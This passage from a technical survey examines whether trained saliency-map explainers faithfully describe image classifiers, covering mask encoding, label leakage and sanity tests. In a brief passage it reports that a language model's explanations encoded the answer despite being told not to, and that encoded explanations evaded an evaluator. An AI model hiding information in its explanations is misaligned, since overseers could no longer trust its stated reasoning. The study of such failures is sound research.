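A backbone can also prevent the explainer from finding evidence, because the explainer can mark only what the backbone's features distinguish. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint patch of noise, as in Bhalla and colleagues' X-ray experiment, and the backbone has learned to ignore such noise. The explainer then cannot locate the patch, however long it trains. An explainer that uses the classifier's own features is less prone to this problem, since those features must respond to the patch in some way.

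Training the explainer on images the classifier was not trained on is a smaller concern. Stalder and colleagues avoid this by using the classifier's own training set, but someone explaining a proprietary classifier has to find other photographs, which can even help. If every polar bear in the original training set stands on snow, an explainer may mark the bear even though the classifier relies on the snow. Photographs of polar bears on rock correct this error, because the classifier gives them a low polar bear score.

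### Habits learned across images

Because an explainer uses the same weights for every image, it tends to learn rules that work well on average. One such rule is "mark the whole animal", which works for many ImageNet classes. The explainer can learn it without boxes or outlines because animals of different classes have so much in common.

Whether the classifier corrects this tendency depends on how much worse its outputs become. One example uses only the masked-in loss and a polar bear photograph in which the bear and the snow cover equal areas.

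| Bear alone gives | Snow alone gives | Loss for marking the bear | Loss for marking the snow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the first case, marking the bear gives a much higher loss than marking the snow, so training against a frozen classifier should lead the explainer to mark the snow. In the second, the loss is nearly the same for both masks. With the area weight of 4 from the earlier example, the difference of 0.02 would disappear if the bear covered half a percent less of the image than the snow. Which region the explainer marks then depends on its own tendencies.

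A map of only the bear would be defensible if the bear and the snow were each sufficient for the classifier to predict "polar bear". But the map wouldn't show that the snow was also sufficient, so users might conclude that the classifier needs a bear and be surprised when it predicts "polar bear" for an empty snowfield.

A masked-out term leaves the explainer much less free to choose which region to mark. In Dabkowski and Gal's version, the term is about 4.9 when only one of the two regions is marked, because the classifier still recognises the polar bear from the other. It falls to about 1.5 when both are marked, if the classifier gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.02 on the rest of the image. If each region fills two fifths of the photograph, marking the second adds 1.6 to the area penalty. The total loss is still lower with both marked, so the best mask covers the bear and the snow.

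Averaging over images can also hide rare cases. Suppose the bear alone is enough in 95% of polar bear photographs, as in the second row, and the classifier needs the snow in the other 5%, as in the first. Always marking the bear then gives an average loss only 0.05 × 1.15 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08 higher than always marking the snow. In a per-image search on one of the rare photographs, the difference would be the full 1.15. The explainer could learn to treat those photographs differently, but only if it can recognise them.

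An explainer's tendency to mark objects matters more if classifiers often use the surroundings, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that they do. When they kept only the inside of the true object box in ImageNet photographs, a VGG-16 classifier's confidence fell by 67.2% on average. Keeping only the outside reduced it by 44.0%. Some of this may be an artifact, since both versions contain large blank areas with straight edges, and the shape of the blank area reveals the object's size. But they saw the same pattern in their own maps, which they fit to each image without a second network. Keeping everything the maps marked reduced confidence by 1.4%. Keeping only the marked parts inside the box reduced it by 62.5%, compared with 34.8% for the marked parts outside. An explainer that marked only the object would leave out much of what this classifier seems to use.

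### Finding objects by the same method

Researchers in weakly supervised localisation want to find objects using only image-level labels. They train nearly the same pairs of networks but don't claim to explain the classifier, so they welcome any outside knowledge that helps find the object.

Hsu, Lin and Chuang (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Saliency Detection with A Category-Driven Map Generator*, train one network to mark a single category, such as bikes, using a classifier that recognises that category. For an image that contains the object, the main part of the loss is

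(f(masked-in image) − 1)² + (f(masked-out image) − 0)²

This combines preservation and deletion, much as Dabkowski and Gal do. The targets of 1 and 0 come from the label. If the classifier scored the whole image at only 0.4, training would still push the score for the masked-in image towards 1. For images without the object, training pushes the map towards zero everywhere, even if the classifier mistakenly detects the object.

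Hsu and colleagues state that their loss assumes most of the regions distinctive to the classifier lie within the object. When the assumption fails, their method locates the object less accurately. An explainer's loss can't rest on the same assumption, because users want the explainer to show them whether the classifier relies on the object.

*Weakly Supervised Salient Object Detection by Learning A Classifier-Driven Map Generator*, the same group's 2019 follow-up, reports that the earlier maps tended to cover only the most distinctive parts of an object because the network had learned from the classifier's scores. To recover the rest, the new method added two sources of information about objects in general: superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and object proposals, which are regions that a separate algorithm rates as likely to contain an object. This is encouraging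 for anyone who trains an explainer, because it suggests that the classifier's responses can confine the maps to those distinctive parts unless other information fills in the whole object.

Shaharabany and Wolf (2021), in *Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization*, come even closer to an explainer. They train an encoder-decoder g against a frozen classifier f to minimise

D(f(I), f(I ⊙ g(I))) + λ · R(g(I))

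where D is the cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs for the original image and the masked-in image, and R penalises the size of the mask. The target is the classifier's own output, so true labels play no direct part in training g. On paper, this is a better objective for explaining a classifier than the one that Hsu and colleagues use.

Yet Shaharabany and Wolf use it to find whole objects by stopping training early. They write that because g trains on many images at once, it learns general patterns before it learns which locations matter for a particular class. The table gives the overlap with the true box for three photographs of birds as training continues. Each epoch is one pass through the training set.

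| Epoch | First bird | Second bird | Third bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 31 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

After one epoch, the maps already cover most of each bird. Later they shrink to the parts that distinguish one species from another, and their overlap with the birds falls by about half. The outline in the early maps comes from patterns that the birds share, and probably also from the encoder, which starts with weights trained on ImageNet. The classifier does not need this outline, since it stays the same while the maps shrink.

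To decide when to stop training, Shaharabany and Wolf draw a box around the largest marked region and calculate the share of the map's total weight that falls inside it. This share drops when the map breaks into separate parts. They choose the epoch with the highest average share on validation images, which requires no ground-truth boxes. On a collection of bird photographs, the method located 82.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 56.0% for class activation mapping.

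Someone who wants an explanation should instead keep training until the maps stop shrinking. Even then, the maps can leave out some of the classifier's evidence because this objective has no masked-out term.

Bounding boxes can influence even a network that never trains on them. Image-level labels alone can't determine where an object is if it always appears with the same surroundings, and *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* calls the task ill-posed. Researchers therefore need another way to choose between versions of a network, and Shaharabany and Wolf note that earlier work has been criticised for using test data to choose settings and checkpoints. Phang and colleagues selected each part of their explainer's design by its localisation error, so the true boxes helped shape the explainer even though its loss didn't include them. Choosing settings by how the classifier responds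 to masked images would avoid this.

### The criticism and the reply

A NIPS reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper asked whose saliency a trained explainer shows. Zhang and colleagues describe such methods as "training another network on additional data", while their own method, Opti-CAM, only adjusts the weights of the classifier's feature maps for each image. *Attention-based pooling for interpretable image recognition* (Torres, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines them similarly. Both definitions, though not criticisms in themselves, point to the difficulty that the second network and its data can add information the classifier never had.

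Schinagl and colleagues reply that their explainer learns from the classifier's responses to altered images, so its maps remain "causally grounded". By contrast, they say, an explainer that learns to copy another method's maps may adopt that method's biases. Stalder and colleagues report that their maps were still faithful to the classifier's predictions even though they trained the explainer on true labels, as long as the classifier did very well on the training set.

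The reply is right about training. When marking the wrong region raises the loss by 1.15, training should override the explainer's outside knowledge, and the later birds in Shaharabany and Wolf's experiment show that it can. The reply is weaker when several regions are about equally good, because the classifier's responses then give no reason to prefer one. It also barely addresses new images, for which a single-pass map only predicts which regions would do best in a test on the classifier.

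Schinagl and colleagues come close to saying this when they call the explainer's contribution a "learned, metric-aligned prior". In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence, which here comes from the optional refinement steps.

Torres and colleagues avoid the problem by making the trained network part of the model. They add a branch to a frozen classifier that sets how much weight each position in the image receives in the prediction. These weights also serve as a saliency map. Anything the branch has learned about objects now affects the prediction, so it belongs in the explanation. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 74.55% to 74.70% for a ResNet-50 and falling from 83.72% to 83.51% for a ConvNeXt. But the map is the same for every class, so it can't show why the model chose "brown bear" over "polar bear". And because the branch changes the predictions, the map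 explains the new model's decisions, not those the original classifier has already made.

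## Masks that encode the answer

An explainer that has learned a lot about images can classify the image itself and use the mask to pass on the class, which is worse than adding its own detail to the map. Suppose an explainer for handwritten digits keeps a single pixel of each image. For a 0 it keeps the first pixel in the top row, for a 1 the second, and so on up to 9. These pixels are black in almost every image, so their values don't help identify the digit. But a network trained on the masked images can learn that a visible second pixel means 1. It would classify nearly every digit correctly, even though the map marked only a bit of empty background.

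Researchers call it encoding when the explainer's choice of pixels, rather than the content of those pixels, conveys the class to the network that scores the masked images. The risk is greatest when that network is also trained on the masked images.

### The selector and the predictor

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, describe a method called L2X that trains two networks together. The explainer, which papers on this subject call the selector, looks at the whole image and chooses k positions to keep. The predictor receives only those positions, with zeros everywhere else, and learns to reproduce the classifier's output. With f_y(x) for the classifier's probability of class y, g_y for the predictor's and s for the mask, training maximises

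E[ Σ_y f_y(x) · log g_y(x ⊙ s) ]

This formula is meant to find the k positions whose values share the most information with the classifier's output. Measuring that information directly would require the best possible prediction from every set of k positions, so L2X approximates these predictions with a single predictor. Because choosing positions has no useful gradient, L2X adds random noise to the explainer's scores and turns them into soft choices, each with nearly all its weight on one position.

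*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the predictor is a surrogate for the classifier. The information-based reading holds only if the classifier outputs the true class probabilities and the predictor outputs the true probabilities given the selected values. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes the same objective as fitting the explainer and predictor to labels drawn from a fixed classifier. In both accounts, training uses the classifier's outputs only for unmasked images, so it doesn't ensure that the mask reflects how the classifier treats the selected pixels.

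INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, lets the number of positions vary. Its explainer gives each position a separate probability of being kept, and training penalises the number it keeps. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write L2X and INVASE as versions of one joint objective:

maximise E[ log q(y | x ⊙ s) − λ · R(s) ]

Here, q is the predictor, and R(s) grows with the number of positions that the mask s keeps. L2X replaces the penalty with its fixed limit k. The target y can be the true label or a classifier's output.

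### One position for each digit

The joint objective rewards the code from the digit example. The probabilities in the table and the penalty of 0.01 per pixel are made up, and the loss is −ln p plus the penalty.

| Explainer keeps | Pixels | Probability of the right digit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strokes that identify the digit | 50 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| One background pixel, the same for every digit | 1 | 0.10 | 2.31 |
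| One background pixel, a different one for each digit | 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Better training wouldn't prevent this, because encoding the class in the mask is the best solution to the training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove this for any task in which the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many positions as classes. In such tasks, the best explainer never keeps more than one position. For example, identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits, so the mask alone is enough for a perfect prediction. Each further pixel only adds to the penalty.

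Having many classes does little to prevent this encoding. A 7 by 7 grid has only 49 cells, but there are 1,226 ways to keep at most two of them, more than enough for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Jethani and colleagues also show that masks can encode uncertain labels. Each pattern of positions can stand for a whole list of probabilities, such as 60% husky and 40% malamute, so the predictor can output the correct probabilities without using any pixel values.

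### Leaving out the feature that decides

The joint objective can also produce a map that marks only real evidence but omits something essential. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients with chest pain will die. Troponin in the blood is a sign of heart injury. If the troponin result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explainer that selects the heart scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others reveals the troponin result through that choice, so it doesn't need to select troponin.

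They call troponin a control-flow feature because it determines which other features matter. Their second lemma assumes that the label depends on a tree of decisions in which every branch ends in a different set of features. The best solution then leaves out any feature that serves only to choose the branch. To prove this, they compare an explainer that selects every feature used along the branch with one that selects only the features at its end. Each set of end features belongs to one branch, so the selection itself identifies the branch. Both explainers therefore allow equally good predictions, but the one that omits the control-flow feature incurs a smaller penalty.

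Something similar could happen with photographs. A classifier might detect whether there is snow, then use the fur if there is and the shape of the head if there isn't. The map would mark the fur or the head but never the snow.

To test this, Jethani and colleagues used three artificial datasets, each with 11 random numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh number determined which of the others affected the label, so a correct explanation always includes it. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. According to the lemma, they should never select it, but neither method fully optimized its objective, and L2X could sometimes select more numbers than it needed.

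### Training the predictor on random masks

To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on masks that don't depend on the image. For each training image, they keep each position with probability one half. Which positions are kept then carries no information about the class, so the predictor can learn only from the pixel values. With enough training, it should output the true probability of each class given the visible pixels.

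EVAL-X and REAL-X both use a model trained with random masks. EVAL-X is an independent evaluator that scores the masks of any explainer. An evaluator trained on the explainer's own masks, as in retraining tests, could learn how those masks encode the label. REAL-X is an explainer that learns to choose the fewest positions that let its predictor find the right label. The predictor learns from random masks, so it never adapts to the explainer's choices. Training the predictor before the explainer or alongside it gives similar results.

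On the artificial data, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time. But irrelevant features made up 3% to 11% of its selections, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE. There are only 2,048 ways to select from 11 features, so Jethani and colleagues could also check EVAL-X by training a separate network for each selection. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, EVAL-X's scores were at most 0.027 lower than those of the separate networks.

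Images are harder because keeping each of 784 pixels with probability one half leaves about 392 visible, and almost never fewer than 340. The predictor therefore gets almost no training on the sparse masks that explainers produce. Randomly choosing the fraction of pixels to show, and then which pixels, would cover sparse masks much better.

### Digits and chest X-rays

The next table shows results on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while the method's own predictor stayed within five points of a network given the whole image. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the predictor on the explainer's masks.

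| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8% | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X kept a single pixel, and EVAL-X did about as well on L2X's masks as guessing. EVAL-X had hardly any training on single pixels, but no evaluator could identify a digit from one pixel of background. Jethani and colleagues tried L2X with up to 200 pixels and took the smallest number that worked. This does favour extreme results, but someone tuning L2X for sparse maps would do the same.

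Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X gives the clearest evidence that joint training causes the problem, because the two differ only in how the predictor learns. BASE-X marked few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which looks more like poor optimisation than an encoding of the answer. REAL-X also lost seven points under EVAL-X, even though its own predictor had the same kind of training as EVAL-X. Its explainer had probably learned to exploit some of that predictor's errors, much as an adversarial mask exploits a classifier's errors.

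Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A network that saw the whole X-ray was right 78.0% of the time. L2X's predictor reached 75.0% on ten selected squares, but EVAL-X reached 54.0% on the same squares. The figures for BASE-X were 74.3% and 51.7%. Neither EVAL-X result is clearly better than guessing, given two equally common labels and 300 test images. REAL-X had the best results under EVAL-X.

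Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected squares gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X tended to mark the edges of the heart, which doctors use to measure its width. The rankings confirm that the other maps omitted medical evidence, but they can't show that a map is faithful, because a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on a shortcut would also have come last.

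### Why a frozen classifier is less exposed

A frozen classifier can't learn a code. In the digit example, it would not have been trained to treat a visible second pixel as a 1, so Dabkowski and Gal's explainer couldn't use this code. But as Jethani and colleagues object, masked images are unlike those the classifier was trained on, and its responses to them can be arbitrary. An explainer that has recognised the class can search for an adversarial mask, a pattern of kept pixels that happens to make the classifier output that class. This is harder than training a second network to read a code, and defences such as smooth masks and random replacement images make it harder still.

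A mask can easily encode the answer when there are only two classes. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. They kept 4 of 49 patches and made the rest black, and the classifier gave the same answer as for the whole image in 95.8% of cases. Since the classifier had never trained on L2X's masks, this is a better test than the accuracy of L2X's own predictor. However, the classifier also has to call an entirely black image either a 3 or an 8. If it calls it a 3, an explainer could keep four empty corner patches for every 3, and the classifier would still answer 3. This probably isn't what happened, because the published examples mostly mark the parts that distinguish the two digits, but the score alone can't rule it out. Papers that report such a score should also report what the classifier outputs when the whole image is masked.

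When the two networks are trained together and cooperate, as Formby and colleagues' do, the mask can again encode the class, because encoding it in the mask's shape lowers both networks' losses. In CASM, the explainer learns to make the classifier uncertain, so encoding the class would only raise the explainer's loss. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley use surrogates trained with random masks, which gives them much the same protection as REAL-X has.

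### Maps that make a class look too likely

A map can also mislead by leaving out the evidence against a class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage and show that it can affect any method that makes a separate map for each class, including Grad-CAM, LIME and FastSHAP. In their example, a patient's estimated chance of readmission is 55%, based on a hospital note that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". A map for "readmission" can leave out "denies", which raises the estimate based on the remaining words to 80%.

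The same can happen with the photograph of a polar bear on rock. Suppose the classifier gives "polar bear" 0.55 and "brown bear" 0.45, because snow in the distance supports the first class and the rock supports the second. The last column gives the KL divergence between the original output and the output for the masked image.

| Mask keeps | "Polar bear" | "Brown bear" | Loss for "polar bear" | Distance from the original output |
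|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snow | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.159 |
| Some snow and some rock | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

The usual masked-in loss favours the first mask. A user who saw that mask would think the classifier was fairly sure the image showed a polar bear. Fong and colleagues' porcupine example, in which 15% of the photograph scored higher than the whole photograph, may show the same effect.

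Jethani and colleagues proved that maps made with the true label can let a network predict the labels better, on average, than the whole images do. They also found this effect in popular methods on clinical data. The effect inflates any score that rewards a high probability for the true class. Maps that depend only on the image, including maps for the class the classifier predicts, can't have this advantage on average. But an individual map for the predicted class can still exaggerate the classifier's confidence.

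They recommend methods that keep all the class probabilities close to the original, as the second mask does. REAL-X is one such method, and they add two that compute Shapley values, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. These methods give one map per image, so they can't show why the classifier preferred one class to another. A map for each class is still better for that purpose, as long as the user also sees the probabilities for both the masked and the whole image.

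### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give encoding a precise meaning. Let x_v be the values at a set of positions v, and let E_v = 1 mean that the explainer selected exactly those positions. An explainer encodes if, for some selections that it really makes,

q(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ q(y | x_v)

In other words, knowing that the explainer chose these positions changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already has their values.

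Their worked example has three switches, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c is 0. One explainer shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. If we know only that a is 1, the label has a 70% chance of being 1, because half the time it depends on b instead. But the explainer's choice to show a also reveals that c is 1, which raises the chance to 90%.

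The table compares this explainer with three that don't encode the answer. Each score is the average log probability given to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. EVAL-X uses only the values of the selected switches.

| Explainer keeps | Predictor that learns from its masks | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |
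| c, together with a or b | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X lowers the encoding explainer's score but still ranks it above the other explainers that keep one switch. Puli and colleagues prove that the explainer with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. That guarantee applies only if the explainer can keep as many positions as it needs, and most methods limit or penalise the number. Tests that use only the positions left after removing the selected ones do worse, giving the encoding explainer a perfect score because the two remaining switches contain no information about the label.

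Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, also measures how much the selection reveals beyond the values. They prove that it ranks every explainer that doesn't encode the answer above every one that does. But that extra information looks hard to estimate for photographs, because a given selection may occur only once in the training set.

A sensible-looking mask can still encode the answer. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a reviewer has had a terrible day and finds a film "not great". An explainer can use "not great" to identify the review as negative but select the word "terrible", because that word alone is a stronger sign of a bad review. Encoding can also arise without joint training. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* reports that a language model's explanations of film reviews encoded the answer even when the prompt told the model not to.

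### Revealing the image step by step

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive the condition an explainer must meet to avoid leakage completely. The probability of selecting a set of positions may depend only on the values at those positions, so changing a hidden pixel or the label must not change that probability. An explainer that looks at the whole image before choosing will almost always break this rule.

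Oosterhuis and colleagues measured how much existing methods leak using a task with ten binary features, small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that accuracy, as did TabNet, which selects features and predicts within one network. TabNet made perfect predictions from two features, which is impossible if it uses only their values.

REAL-X's failure is surprising, because its predictor never learns a code. The three switches suggest an explanation. Under EVAL-X, which also learns no code, choosing between a and b according to c scored −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always keeping a. The explainer improves its score by showing values that happen to point to the right answer, even though random masks stop the predictor from inferring the answer from the positions shown.

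Oosterhuis and colleagues propose an alternative called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which starts with the whole image hidden. At each step, the explainer decides whether to stop and, if not, which position to reveal next. It bases both decisions only on what it has already revealed, and it can't hide a position again. A pixel that is never revealed doesn't influence any decision, so the mask can't contain information about it.

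SUWR stayed close to the calculated limit without exceeding it. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing, it was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of selected pixels or patches. REAL-X did worse than even a method that keeps the same pixels in every image, possibly because leakage makes it overfit. SUWR classified one picture of a bag from four patches, one of them empty. A person would be unlikely to choose the empty patch, but the user can be certain that the prediction used only those four patches.

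However, that certainty applies only to SUWR's own predictor. To explain an existing classifier, the predictor would have to learn to copy it, and the map would show what the copy needed. The explainer also has to use the same rule for its first step on every image, because none of the image has been revealed yet. On a photograph divided into 14 by 14 patches, SUWR might reveal many patches of sky before it reached the bear. Revealing one patch at a time could take up to 196 steps, which loses much of the speed that makes trained explainers attractive. For explaining an existing classifier, it is probably more practical to keep that classifier frozen and use good defences against adversarial masks, even though this can't guarantee that nothing leaks.

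### Hiding the mask with random values

The explainer can encode the answer in its mask only if the predictor can tell which positions were removed. L2X and INVASE make this easy by setting removed values to zero. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proposes replacing each one with a random draw from the values that the same feature takes elsewhere in the data, so that a removed value looks like any other. The explainer and predictor can then train together, which is simpler than REAL-X's separate training and doesn't require a predictor that works for every possible selection.

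Hide&Seek mixes each feature with its replacement instead of removing it entirely. It uses the earlier formula for a masked image, with random values in place of the replacement image. Mixing provides a gradient, so training doesn't need the complicated methods that INVASE and REAL-X use to handle yes-or-no choices. The loss is the cross-entropy of the prediction plus λ times the average mask value. λ starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, because a strong penalty at the start can trap the networks in a poor solution.

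Ellinson and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data much like the data Jethani and colleagues used, where the sign of the eleventh feature acts as a switch. The table covers the three tasks with a switch.

| Method | Switch selected | Relevant features found | Share of selections that were irrelevant | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 3–4% | 5 seconds |
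| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 4–15% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 1–9% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 47–65% | 3 seconds |

INVASE's 51% matches a calculation by Ellinson and colleagues. If an explainer removes the switch whenever it is negative, the predictor can learn that a zero means "negative", so the switch is missing from half of the explanations with no loss of accuracy. Counting the switch as selected every time would have raised INVASE's share of relevant features found to nearly 100%, so encoding accounts for almost all of the relevant features it missed. L2X's row is less reliable, because L2X found about 80% of the relevant features in Jethani and colleagues' tests.

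Hide&Seek still selected the switch more than 99% of the time when all the features were strongly correlated. It did less well on real credit card customer data with artificial labels. It found 87% to 96% of the relevant features on the tasks with a switch, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. REAL-X was worse on both measures in two of the three tasks and found far fewer relevant features in the third.

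Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible with all-or-nothing masks and replacements that fit the values the explainer kept. But they treat the selected positions as fixed, whereas an explainer chooses them after seeing the image. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black or white whatever the class, and images of cats and dogs are equally common. The explainer could keep the pixel if it is white in a cat image or black in a dog image, and otherwise replace it with black or white at random. Half of the replacements would also have the matching colour, so the predictor could identify the class 75% of the time from this pixel alone. A penalty on the mask discourages the explainer from passing on the class this way, which may be why the experiments show no sign of it.

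Photographs pose a more practical problem for Hide&Seek, because it draws each feature's replacement separately and neighbouring pixels are usually similar. A random pixel in a clear sky stands out, so a predictor could easily learn to spot the removed positions and read a code from them. The only image test used MNIST 3s and 8s, where Hide&Seek and REAL-X both consistently marked the left-hand curves that distinguish the two digits. Ellinson and colleagues judged those maps by eye and didn't score them with an independent evaluator. No one has yet done such scoring on photographs, so training the predictor on random masks remains the better-tested protection against position codes.

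## Testing whether a trained explainer describes its classifier

A map can look convincing even if it encodes the answer or comes mostly from what the explainer has learned about objects. No single test detects all of these failures, so an audit needs several. It makes sense to start by checking whether the maps depend on the classifier at all, and to end by testing the explainer on classifiers built to rely on known evidence.

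### Scrambling the classifier

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the parameter randomisation test, which randomises the classifier's trained weights layer by layer, from output to input, and compares each new map with the original. If the maps stay the same, they can't describe anything the classifier has learned. The test can only reject a method, because maps that change may still be wrong.

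Guided backpropagation, a propagation method that discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps did not change even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a classifier nor training data. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when it was computed with the sign of each value included. Judging this test by eye or with a single measure is therefore risky.

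These methods all compute their maps from the classifier, but many trained explainers don't, which is why the test provided so little information about P-TAME and T-TAME.

| What the explainer receives | Maps after scrambling, explainer unchanged | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the image | Identical | None |
| The image and the predicted class | Change if the predicted class changes | Only that the explainer uses its class selector |
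| The classifier's feature maps | Change because the input has changed | Very little |

An explainer that takes only the image as input automatically fails the test, even if training tied its maps closely to the original classifier. An explainer that uses the classifier's features would pass even if it had learned only the outlines of objects.

The test is meaningful only if the explainer is retrained against the scrambled classifier, with the same images, backbone and settings. Even then, a pass is weak evidence, because a network with random weights tends to give nearly the same output for every image. No mask changes that output much, so the area penalty may shrink every mask to nothing. A failure is more informative, because if the retrained explainer still outlines the polar bear, the outline must come from the labels, the images or the backbone.

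### Shuffling the labels

In their data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues train a second classifier on the same images with randomly shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of the training images right, which it can do only by memorising them. This classifier is a better comparison than one with random weights because it responds to what is in an image, although its responses have nothing to do with the true classes.

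Phang and colleagues applied this test to their explainers for a frozen and a co-trained classifier. The table shows how similar the maps for the normal classifier were to those for the classifier with shuffled labels. Identical maps would score 1 on every measure.

| Measure of similarity | Frozen classifier | Co-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, ignoring signs | −0.069 | 0.129 |
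| Rank correlation, with signs | 0.037 | 0.133 |
| Structural similarity | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Similarity of edge directions | 0.488 | 0.519 |

The first three measures are close to zero. The edge similarity is much higher, probably because the explainer enlarges coarse grids into square blocks, so any two of its masks share some edges. A useful reference would be the similarity between two explainers trained for the same classifier from different random starts.

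Phang and colleagues' explainers also passed the parameter randomisation test: their saliency maps became less similar to the originals as more of the classifier's layers were randomised. But the explainers take the classifier's feature maps as input, and Phang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the explainers for either test. If they didn't, both results were almost guaranteed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of parameter randomisation also depend on the images used. In a photograph with a single object, maps for a trained and a random network may overlap because there is nothing else to mark. On specially made images with several objects, guided backpropagation passed the test, doing as well as plain gradients. An explainer that fails on ordinary photographs is therefore worth testing on images with more than one object before it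 is rejected.

### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy could fall just because the classifier had never seen images with missing pixels. The paper repeats the training five times for each share of pixels removed.

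Both of Phang and colleagues' explainers passed this test. Accuracy fell steeply as they removed more of the marked pixels, and it fell further with the co-trained explainer. This is good evidence that the masks cover a lot of information about the labels, but the new classifier can use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the original recognises polar bears by the snow, and a faithful map marks only the snow. Without the snow, the new classifier learns to recognise the bear, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores badly. A map of both the bear and the snow would score better. The same problem occurs with images made of two identical halves, and this problem may be why the co-trained explainer did better.

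Remove-and-retrain can also reward encoding. In the earlier three-switch example, c determines whether the label usually matches a or b. The table shows the best accuracy a new classifier could reach without the marked switches and with only those switches.

| Explainer marks | Accuracy without the marked switches | Accuracy with only the marked switches |
|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 50% | 90% |
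| Always a | 70% | 70% |
| Always c | 70% | 50% |
| c, together with a or b | 50% | 90% |

The first explainer encodes the value of c in its choice of which switches to mark, but never marks c itself. It marks half as many switches as the explainer that marks all the evidence, yet both get the best possible score in both versions of the test. When only the marked switches are visible, the new classifier learns to infer c from which switches are marked. When the marked switches are removed, the remaining ones contain no information about the label, so the test doesn't detect that c is missing from the map.

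An evaluator trained on random masks, such as Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X, can't learn this kind of code, but it can still miss explanations that use one. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), encoded explanations of film reviews with only ten word fragments reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to escape detection.

Smooth maps also have an advantage in remove-and-retrain. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and Fong and colleagues' search did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. When InputIBA's maps were smoothed, it performed as well as the other two. The likely reason is that a new classifier can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a solid missing block. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)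 also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in this test and in ROAD, which needs no retraining. Trained explainers usually produce smooth maps, so a fair comparison would blur the other methods' maps by a similar amount.

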